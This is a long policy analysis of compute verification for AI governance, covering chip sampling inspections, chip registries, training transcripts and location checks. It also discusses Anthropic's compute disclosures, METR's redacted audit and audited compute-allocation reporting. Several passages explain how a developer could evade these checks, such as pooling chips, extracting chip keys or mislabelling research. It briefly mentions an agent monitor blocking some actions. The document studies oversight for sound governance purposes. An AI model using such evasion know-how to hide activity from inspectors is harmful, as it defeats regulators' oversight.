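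A training run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly above the American states' threshold, would need about 4,030 H100s running at full speed for a year. That is 4% of the chips at a company with 100,000 H100s. With a snapshot every ten days and inspections every 30 days, 95% of the chips in the run will have saved a snapshot, so p, the share of the company's chips that hold evidence of the run, is about 3.8%. The inspector needs to check about 60 chips over the year, or five a month, for a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end.

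Smaller runs and larger stocks of chips need far more inspections a year:

| Size of the forbidden run | Owner has 1,000 chips | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP (Google's PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | Too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |

The method therefore suits rules for the largest runs and would be very laborious for small ones. A snapshot from before a run passed the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. The stated odds therefore apply only to runs of at least twice the limit. An inspector who wants the same odds for runs at the limit has to plan inspections as if the limit were half as large, which roughly doubles their number.

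A developer can't make a training run much harder to detect by changing how many chips it uses and for how long. With fewer chips for longer, each inspection is less likely to find the run, but there are more inspections, and Shavit calculates that the overall chance of detection falls by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time raises the chance of detection.

Companies that pooled a few chips each would be harder to catch, and an inspector would have to treat them as one owner. Shavit estimated that finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere among 10 million fast chips would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

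The design works best against a developer that understates the size of a run everyone knows about. Suppose a company uses 20,000 H100s at half their peak speed for a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, then claims that it stopped at 9 × 10^25, below the threshold. The undeclared last quarter of the run takes about 35 days, and in that time about 97% of the chips save at least one snapshot. If the company owns no other chips, an inspector who inspects one chip at random will almost certainly find weights that the declared run can't explain.

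### A register of chip owners

An inspector can't sample chips that a company has hidden. Shavit therefore proposes an international register of AI chips. It would record each chip when it leaves the factory, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips. It would then track the chip through each holder to its owner. If a chip disappeared on the way, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Owners would report sales and damaged chips, and the random inspections would show whether their reports were accurate.

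Chips already in use are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI matched just 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

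Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous models come to need less compute, the search for hidden chips will fail before other kinds of enforcement do. Spreading training over many smaller sites weakens any monitoring that looks for large clusters.

These gaps matter more for a treaty between rival countries than for supervising a well-known company. To hide a large run, such a company would have to acquire thousands of chips without the purchases appearing in anyone's sales records.

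Like Sastry and colleagues, Shavit would leave out consumer hardware, and accepts that small training runs will go undetected as a result. Some data-centre chips would also need an exemption, because their owners use them for other work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. An inspector could then vouch only for the monitored chips.

### Which rules the records could enforce

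A verified transcript contains much more than a compute total. With it, an inspector could enforce:

- **Size limits.** The transcript shows how much compute the run used, so a government could require reports or advance approval above a threshold.
- **Bans on certain training data.** The inspector could search a sample of the data for forbidden material, such as code for breaking into computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that programs for detecting AI-written text could help enforce a limit on synthetic data.
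- **Required tests.** The inspector could run an agreed test on the finished model and check that its score stays below a limit.
- **Required safety training.** A government could make developers give a model extra training that makes accidents less likely, and the transcript would show whether they had done it.

This partly answers the objection that compute figures don't show how careful a developer is. Shavit argues that such checks would especially help cautious companies, which could spend time on safety without fearing that a rival was secretly cutting corners.

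Good judgement is much harder to verify. A transcript can't show whether managers took a worrying test result seriously, or whether the required test was the right one. California's law makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks, but many decisions these cover, such as whether to release a model, leave no trace on a chip.

The design also does not cover what people do with a finished model. Someone who obtains the weights can run them on consumer hardware, and removing the model's safeguards would probably take too little training for inspectors to catch by sampling chips.

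### Progress on recomputation since 2023

Two groups have recently made training records easier to check, although only for small models. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn dealt with the rounding problem by writing software that makes different kinds of chip add numbers in the same order and round them in the same way. They then trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and should get the published result, down to the last bit. The inspector therefore no longer has to allow for small differences, which a developer might use to hide a few undeclared pieces of data.

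Training cost about five times as much as it would have with standard software. By the usual formula, the run took about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/26,000 of the American states' threshold.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method with much less overhead. The software takes a compact fingerprint of the model after every training step, adds it to a signed chain of records, and repeats randomly chosen steps to check them. In tests on models of up to two billion parameters, this increased running time by at most 19%. The fast version relies on a program that runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter it. A government checking a determined opponent might not accept that assumption.

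For a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP that would otherwise cost $170 million, an extra 19% would add $32 million, while quintupling the cost would add $680 million. Shavit expected developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

Both methods show that a developer trained a particular model as it said, but not that it trained nothing else, so an inspector would still need the chip samples and the register.

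Electrical measurements might help find undeclared training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current flowing into a GPU for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training or doing inference. A program fitted only to measurements from idling and inference then flagged at least 99.9% of the measurements taken during training, including training disguised in five ways. When the GPU alternated between inference and hidden training, the program detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

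It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if that rate held, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method can also fail without anyone noticing if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording what normal work looks like.

### What works now and what needs new chips

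Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated how feasible each measure was and how many years it would take to prepare. They assumed that the cheats would be governments with billions of dollars to spend. Ansari later used a scale with four levels. "Near-term" measures need engineering but no basic research, while those that need research have no working prototype. The ratings for the main parts of the design, and for some related measures, are:

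| Measure | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Ansari, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting declared data centres | High, under 1 year | Usable now |
| Registering chips and their owners | High, under 1 year | Near-term |
| Keeping training transcripts | High, under 1 year | Not rated separately |
| Recomputing part of a transcript | Medium, 1–5 years | Needs research |
| Locating chips by signal timing | High, 2–4 years | Near-term if done in software |
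| Monitoring a chip with a secure processor | Medium, 2–5 years | Needs research |

Today's data centres could therefore support a simpler version of the design. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and require developers to keep transcripts. They could then compare this evidence with power use and with records that cloud companies already hold. They could also limit the network connections between small groups of chips, such as groups of 128. Scher and Thiergart find this promising because each group could still run models that answer users' questions in text, but data would move too slowly between groups for a large training run. The limits might also slow permitted work with images and video.

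The trusted cluster is harder to arrange. Scher and Thiergart point out that model weights and code may be among a country's most sensitive secrets, so each side has to trust that the cluster won't leak them. Inspectors could instead read the developer's code on site, which needs no new technology but exposes even more.

Reliable snapshots need more secure hardware. The H100 can already check that its firmware is genuine and count the operations it performs. But its designers meant these features for cloud security and debugging, and they don't protect the chip from an owner who attacks it physically. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip monitoring, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work had begun in April 2026, monitoring would not be widespread until late 2031 at the earliest.

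Adding a secure processor to existing chips could be faster. It would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version that only verifies location would take one to two years to develop and about a year to manufacture and install.

A government supervising its own companies could rely on weaker protections. Ansari expects ordinary companies to attack mostly the software, while governments with the right laboratories could take the chips apart. Approved firmware and similar existing protections can, in principle, stop most attacks by companies. Ansari argues that even against a government, the hardware only has to show evidence of tampering, because few governments could secretly modify thousands of chips one at a time.

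### Verifying where chips are

The United States is closest to requiring checks on chips' location. In the most technical version, a trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the chip's location further. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method fails if someone extracts the key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place.

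The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require checks on exported chips to prevent smuggling to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Department of Commerce a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose signal timing or "periodic" inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text doesn't require random or short-notice visits, so an owner could prepare for them. The sampling arithmetic supports this objection because it assumes that the owner can't predict the inspections.

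The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the company never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

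By December 8, 2026, the House had included the act in its annual defence bill. Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The act would help build a register of chips abroad, but it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, where the largest American developers do much of their training. It also doesn't require anyone to record what a chip computes.

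## Anthropic's compute figures and the problem of trade secrets

No American law requires developers to record what their chips compute, so outsiders depend largely on what companies choose to reveal. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a breakdown of its research compute, filed accounts for a stock-market listing, and let outside evaluators study its research. It kept most of the evidence those evaluators found most useful out of their public report, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

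### One week of research compute

On September 17, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing AI development, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company measured how much of its AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

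Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute from July 13 to 20, and AI-led research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The percentages can overlap, since a safety experiment led by Claude could count towards both. They are shares of R&D compute only, which excludes the chips that serve customers.

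The safety share also depends on what counts as safety. Testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons clearly counts. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer, but also easier to sell. If a company spends 4% of its research compute on tests and safety experiments and another 10% on training that does both, it could truthfully report a safety share of either 4% or 14%.

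According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of research compute doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort. The share can fall while safety work grows. If safety compute rises from 6 units to 9 and other research compute doubles from 94 to 188, the share drops from 6% to 4.6%.

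### How Anthropic measured AI's share of the work

To measure how much research AI performs, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, chat messages and other documents from July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

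By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it fully autonomously. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement without the internal records, and using Claude to rate Claude could add further error. The 26% is more than twice the 12% share of compute. Claude may have led tasks that needed less compute than average, or it may have taken on more work between July and August.

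IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system, which reviews finished work, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection and sent the 50 or so most serious to people. A regulator would learn more about how carefully the company behaves from these oversight figures than from the 6%, although it would still need to know how many dangerous actions both systems missed.

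### The compute bill in the stock-market filing

Anthropic filed for its IPO on October 26. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Most of that went to R&D, and the company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers.

It is tempting to combine the two disclosures. If two thirds of the bill was for research, that would be about $5.9 billion, and 6% of it would be about $360 million for safety in six months. But the 6% comes from a week in July, after the half-year had ended, and Anthropic's spending was changing fast. According to Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, compute costs rose 64% from the first quarter to the second and 77% from the second to the third. If these percentages use the same definition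 of compute costs as the $8.9 billion, then:

First quarter: $8.9 billion ÷ (1 + 1.64) ≈ $3.4 billion

Second quarter: $3.4 billion × 1.64 ≈ $5.5 billion

Third quarter: $5.5 billion × 1.77 ≈ $9.8 billion

By this estimate, Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter than in the whole first half.

Spending is also a poor measure of chip time, because the price of an hour on a chip varies. In the third quarter, Anthropic had $5 billion of short-term compute expenses at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. If research and serving customers each used half the chip-hours, but the research chips cost twice as much per hour, research would make up two thirds of the cost.

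The same chips doing the same work can also add different amounts to a quarter's expenses, depending on the type of contract. Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services, which it recorded as an expense when the capacity became available. It now increasingly leases equipment directly, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accountants treat such leases more like investments and spread the cost over time.

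Accountants and researchers may also classify work differently. A program that screens customers' messages for dangerous requests is safety work, but an accountant might treat its compute as a cost of serving customers. Idle chips do no research, but accountants must still assign their cost to a category. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that the filing does not show how much of its contracted capacity Anthropic is using.

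They want the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to protect investors by requiring AI companies to report standard operating figures, as it already requires of oil and gas producers. A safety regulator would need somewhat different categories, but it would also need common definitions. The filing has one advantage over a blog post because a company can face legal liability for false statements in it. However, auditors have checked only the annual accounts, and the 2026 figures are unaudited.

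### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had much better access than investors did. It published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and that they interviewed about 15 employees. It adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

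The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and the training compute used in each domain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was an index that combines benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4.

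This is more cautious than what Anthropic's own staff believed. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, describes a March poll of 130 researchers in which the median respondent thought AI had roughly quadrupled their output, though the company expected the true gain to be lower. The two numbers measure different things, since a researcher who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

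METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the true share is below half. The argument uses a simple model in which the pace of progress depends on research labour, whether human or AI, and on the compute available for experiments:

Progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

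Progress doubles if a company doubles both labour and compute, but rises only by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, if AI doubles the labour and the company adds no compute. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for its researchers when they become more productive, so some of the speed-up that METR credits to AI comes from extra chips.

According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Both claims could be true if compute for experiments grew faster than compute for training the final models. If Tadepalli is right, a regulatory limit on research compute would slow progress more than METR's estimate suggests. Anthropic's published breakdown can't settle the dispute because it covers only one week and so doesn't show growth. A few years of quarterly totals for research compute would help a great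 deal without describing any individual experiment.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could publish its broad conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on them. The findings did depend on them, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. These included an analysis of possible bottlenecks in AI research, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.

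Anthropic's August risk report shows why it mattered that METR could read the originals. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

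The difference matters because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Someone who read only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was.

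Secrecy had caused less trouble in earlier reviews. METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to a report on the risk of sabotage by its models were justified on balance. In early 2026 four companies let METR study the AI agents they used internally, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that, apart from exceptions it noted, they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Unlike evidence about misbehaving agents, which may embarrass a company, evidence about what makes research faster is worth money to its competitors.

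### Which compute facts would help a rival

The trade-secret objection is reasonable for some compute figures, but not all. A rival who learned that Anthropic spent 6% of its research compute on safety would still not know how to build a better model. Total spending is hardly a secret, since Anthropic has already told investors about its compute bill and the size of its major contracts.

Broad shares reveal more when a company reports them often. Suppose a company normally uses 6 units of compute a week on safety and 94 on other research, then rents 50 more for a large training run. The safety share falls from 6% to 4% that week, and a competitor might guess that a new model is coming. If the run began in the last week of a quarter, the quarterly average would fall only to 5.8%, and competitors would learn even less if the company published it a few months late.

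Finer categories can disclose a method. If a company moved a large part of its compute from ordinary training to reinforcement learning, a rival could infer that the technique was paying off and save itself months of experiments. The following table applies this reasoning to other facts:

| Fact | Value to a rival | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute per quarter | Low for companies that already publish their spending | Public |
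| Broad shares per quarter | Low | Public |
| Broad shares per week | Moderate, because they can reveal timing | Auditor, or the public after a delay |
| Size and date of the next training run | High | Auditor or regulator |
| Compute spent on each training technique | High | Auditor |
| Data, code and settings | Very high | As few people as possible |

The figures that a company can safely publish would show whether it is devoting more of its compute to capabilities research, but not how close AI is to doing that research by itself, which is what METR was trying to find out. The need to protect trade secrets is a serious obstacle to publishing evidence on that question, though not to letting an auditor see it.

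### How far an auditor's access solves the problem

METR's work shows that an outsider can examine valuable secrets and publish a useful conclusion without revealing them. But everyone else then has to trust the outsider. Tadepalli, for example, can use a model to dispute METR's 80% figure but can't test that model against the redacted data. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might have read it differently.

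Officials have also failed to obtain the redacted information. On November 27 Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

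The refusal goes further than the trade-secret argument requires. Legislators could read the document in confidence without rival developers seeing it, although a committee may be more likely to leak it than a small team of evaluators. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes metrics of this kind and suggests sharing the most sensitive only with governments or auditors. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report.

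Anthropic also decided what METR could see and publish. Its stated reason for withholding information is partly commercial and partly about safety, since helping competitors could speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow. An outsider can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. METR could report that Anthropic had used its right to redact, but could not overrule it. The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 will solve the problem of access, but the public will still see only a summary and a redacted copy.

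Using several evaluators would make the system less dependent on one team's judgement. In September, Anthropic promised to bring in people from more than one organisation to check its safety practices and monitor measures such as the compute shares. It said they would have access like that of its own risk staff. Amodei (2026) wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had begun working with them.

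### Figures from other developers

Compute figures exist for the other leading developers, but they measure different things. Here are some examples, with each company's part in METR's study of early 2026:

| Developer | Example of a compute figure | Who produced it | Took part in METR's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety's share of R&D compute in one week of 2026 | The company | Yes |
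| Google | Inference's share of machine-learning energy, 2019–2021 | The company | Yes |
| Meta | Training compute of Llama 3.1 | The company | Yes |
| OpenAI | Training compute of GPT-4 | Outside researchers | Yes |
| xAI | Training compute of Grok 3 | Outside researchers | No |

Nobody could use these figures to rank the companies by how much of their compute they devote to safety. Meta's number would help a regulator apply a compute threshold, but it covers only one model and none of the company's other research. Google's is an old estimate of energy use. The accounts of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet, also include large advertising businesses, so their total spending on computers is a poor measure of their AI research.

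Access for evaluators is easier to compare. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR also lists separate tests of the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents. xAI, which went to court to avoid publishing a summary of its training data, is not among the past partners METR lists.

### Whether publication has changed conduct

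Amodei believes that when one company is open, others follow. Amodei says that job candidates who turn down a rival often tell the rival they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that the rival then becomes more interested in the same practice "almost without fail". Publication could plausibly spread this way without a law, because talented researchers are scarce. But the evidence is a chief executive's recollection of the success of the company's own strategy.

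Outside criticism has had a more visible effect on Anthropic's reporting. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to revise the public version and urged it to report more evidence that would give early notice of AI progress. The September measures provide such evidence, although METR's advice may not have prompted them.

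Better reporting does not guarantee more careful development. There is no clear public case of a developer moving compute from capabilities research to safety because it had published a figure. Anthropic wrote that it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing, but it did not predict that publishing them would be enough to shift them.

The Gender Shades project, which led IBM to improve its face-analysis system, had advantages that Anthropic's compute figures lack. Its researchers tested several companies' systems in the same way, so customers could see whose product was worse, and IBM could show that it had fixed the problem. Publishing safety's share of compute could put similar pressure on AI developers only if rival companies reported it regularly under the same definition and outsiders checked the numbers, as *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and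 Dean, 2026) proposes.

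## Audited disclosure of how companies divide their compute

Larsen and Dean call their proposal verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). A company would regularly report how it divides its compute among uses, and an independent auditor would verify the report. They propose using the reports to enforce a cap on capabilities research, the work that makes AI models more capable.

Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and advocates pacing. Their colleague Lifland (2026) made the general case for such disclosures in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a week before their plan appeared on November 17, 2026. Lifland puts his confidence at "medium", and Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

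Compute thresholds like California's apply to one model at a time. A cap on the share of its compute a company uses for research would also limit the experiments, data generation and AI agents that lead to better training methods, even if no single job is very large. To enforce it, someone has to account for all of the company's chips.

### Four steps from log to audit

The company first builds a database that accounts for every GPU-hour it uses. Each entry gives the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry also lists the code and datasets, and links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it gives the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is later used in training. One hypothetical entry in Larsen and Dean's diagram records a training program, its dataset and 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips.

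The database would also hold the text of customers' conversations, except where the company has agreed not to retain it. An auditor could probably check most customer work from bills and token counts without reading the conversations.

In the second step, the company converts its chips to a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, and uses AI and human reviewers to classify each job as capabilities work or not. It also estimates how much compute was idle, including spare chips, downtime and new machines not yet in service.

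The ratio used to convert newer chips into H100-equivalents can considerably change the share of compute that a company reports for research. Suppose a company uses 60,000 new chips for research and 850,000 H100s for everything else. If it counts each new chip as 2.5 H100s, research accounts for 150,000 of 1 million H100-equivalents, or 15%. If each is really worth 3.5 H100s for this work, the share is 210,000 of 1.06 million, or almost 20%. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

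The third step is publication, perhaps every two weeks. The report would give the share of compute for each use, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute in that group, the chance that at least one would appear in the report is:

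1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If they used only 1%, the chance would be about 26%. Someone would also have to recognise from the description that the label was wrong.

A delay before publication would make the reports less useful to competitors. Larsen and Dean suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California requires, where a misleading statement can bring a fine. They suggest later putting the figures in financial filings or another channel with serious penalties for false statements. They expect this liability to make chief executives and boards check the numbers carefully themselves.

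Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Lifland separates checking that the company used the compute the auditor can see as claimed from checking that it has no other compute. The logs help with the first check. Ruling out other compute requires an inventory of chips, which purchase records, electricity use or chip-level checks like Shavit's could support. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can verify now or in the near future.

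Larsen and Dean doubt that the basic version would work against a company determined to misreport. A cap on research compute would increase the temptation, because a company could exceed it by concealing GPU-hours spent on research. They therefore propose additional auditing measures.

### The illustration in GPU-hours

Larsen and Dean illustrate the plan with an imaginary company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research. If the company has one million H100-equivalents, its total for a two-week report is:

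1,000,000 × 24 × 14 = 336 million GPU-hours

Their percentages then give these amounts, in millions of GPU-hours:

| Use of compute | Share before | GPU-hours before | Share after | GPU-hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 215.0 | 19% | 63.8 |
| Customer work reused for training | 2% | 6.7 | 1% | 3.4 |
| Other customer work | 19% | 63.8 | 51% | 171.4 |
| Programs that screen for misuse | 4% | 13.4 | 11% | 37.0 |
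| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 13.4 | 11% | 37.0 |
| Idle | 7% | 23.5 | 7% | 23.5 |

The first two rows make up the capabilities total, which falls from 66% to 20%. Customer work reused for training counts toward this total because a model's answers to customers can become training data for its successor. The change frees about 155 million GPU-hours. Customers get 70% of this, and the rest is split equally between misuse screening and non-capabilities research. The company could therefore earn more from its existing models while it slowed work on new ones.

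Before the change, non-capabilities research takes about 6% of all research compute, close to the safety share that Anthropic reported for one week in July. Afterwards it takes 37%, mostly because capabilities research has shrunk.

The company in the illustration would still exceed the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean use to estimate the delay. The cap would allow 50.4 million GPU-hours of capabilities work, and the company uses 67.2 million.

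An earlier, stricter plan, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), suggested that companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave 5%, or 16.8 million GPU-hours, for everything else.

### How much a 6% error could hide

Larsen and Dean think their additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. Their summary of the auditing plan gives no base for this percentage. It could mean 6% of all the company's compute or 6% of its reported capabilities figure. For a company that reports exactly 15%, the two readings give very different results:

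| | 6% of all compute | 6% of the capabilities figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported GPU-hours in two weeks | 20.2 million | 3.0 million |
| True capabilities share | 21% | 15.9% |
| Time needed to perform 10^26 FLOP with the unreported compute | Less than 6 weeks | About 37 weeks |

The last row assumes H100s running at half their peak speed. The first reading seems more likely, because the disclosures express every use as a share of total compute. If that reading is right, a company could exceed the cap by 40% without the auditor being able to prove it, and could use the excess to train a model above the American states' threshold every six weeks.

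A regulator could allow for the error by capping the reported share at 9%, so that the true share would not exceed 15%. An honest company would then lose two fifths of the research compute that the 15% cap was supposed to allow.

The same error matters much less for checking whether a company has slowed down at all. A fall from 66% to 20% is 46 percentage points, nearly eight times the error. Small categories are harder to check. Non-capabilities research takes only 4% of compute in the first half of the illustration, so an error of 6% of all compute could be larger than the whole category.

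### What counts as capabilities research

Auditors also need a definition that different people would apply in the same way. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Training better models, experimenting with algorithms, and creating or filtering data clearly qualify. They admit many cases are hard to classify.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three criteria for a workable definition:

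- Cutting the compute spent on these activities should substantially slow AI progress.
- This should remain true even if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label.
- The definition should be fairly simple, so that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply it.

A rule that counted everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield would still exclude narrow kinds of safety work and product development. Companies could then use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and public access to the models would spread power and knowledge of what the models can do. If auditors found the exclusions too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping them. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they don't mind mistakes about projects that use little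 compute.

Consider three projects that each use 1.5% of the imaginary company's compute, or about 5 million GPU-hours in two weeks.

The first trains a model to follow instructions more reliably, which makes it both safer and more useful. Under Larsen and Dean's definition this is capabilities research, so the company would have to fit it under the cap even if it did the work mainly for safety.

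The second project tests whether AI agents can carry out AI research without help. Regulators would want to know the result, and a test does not itself improve a model. But if a program can score the test's tasks, the company can reuse them to train models with reinforcement learning. An auditor could accept the project as safety work after confirming from the logs that no training job had used the tasks.

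The third project develops software that halves the cost of answering customers. The software would also make the company's own research agents cheaper to run, as well as reinforcement learning, which needs huge numbers of attempts. This project fails Westover and Sheffield's second criterion if a company can call it product development and still get most of the benefit for research. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that such efficiency gains would continue even if companies had to use all their compute for customers.

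A company that left out all three could report 10.5% instead of 15% without falsifying any logs. The difference is almost as large as an error of 6% of all compute. A regulator could reduce such disputes by publishing rulings on particular projects, as tax authorities do, and applying them to every company.

The August plan avoids part of the problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would then pay for the compute and share the benefit with its competitors. The project would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it to perhaps 25% if the results were good. However, companies might keep their best models and methods out of any experiment they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to the systems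 that matter most. The project would let auditors approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design.

### Whether other pacing rules need these accounts

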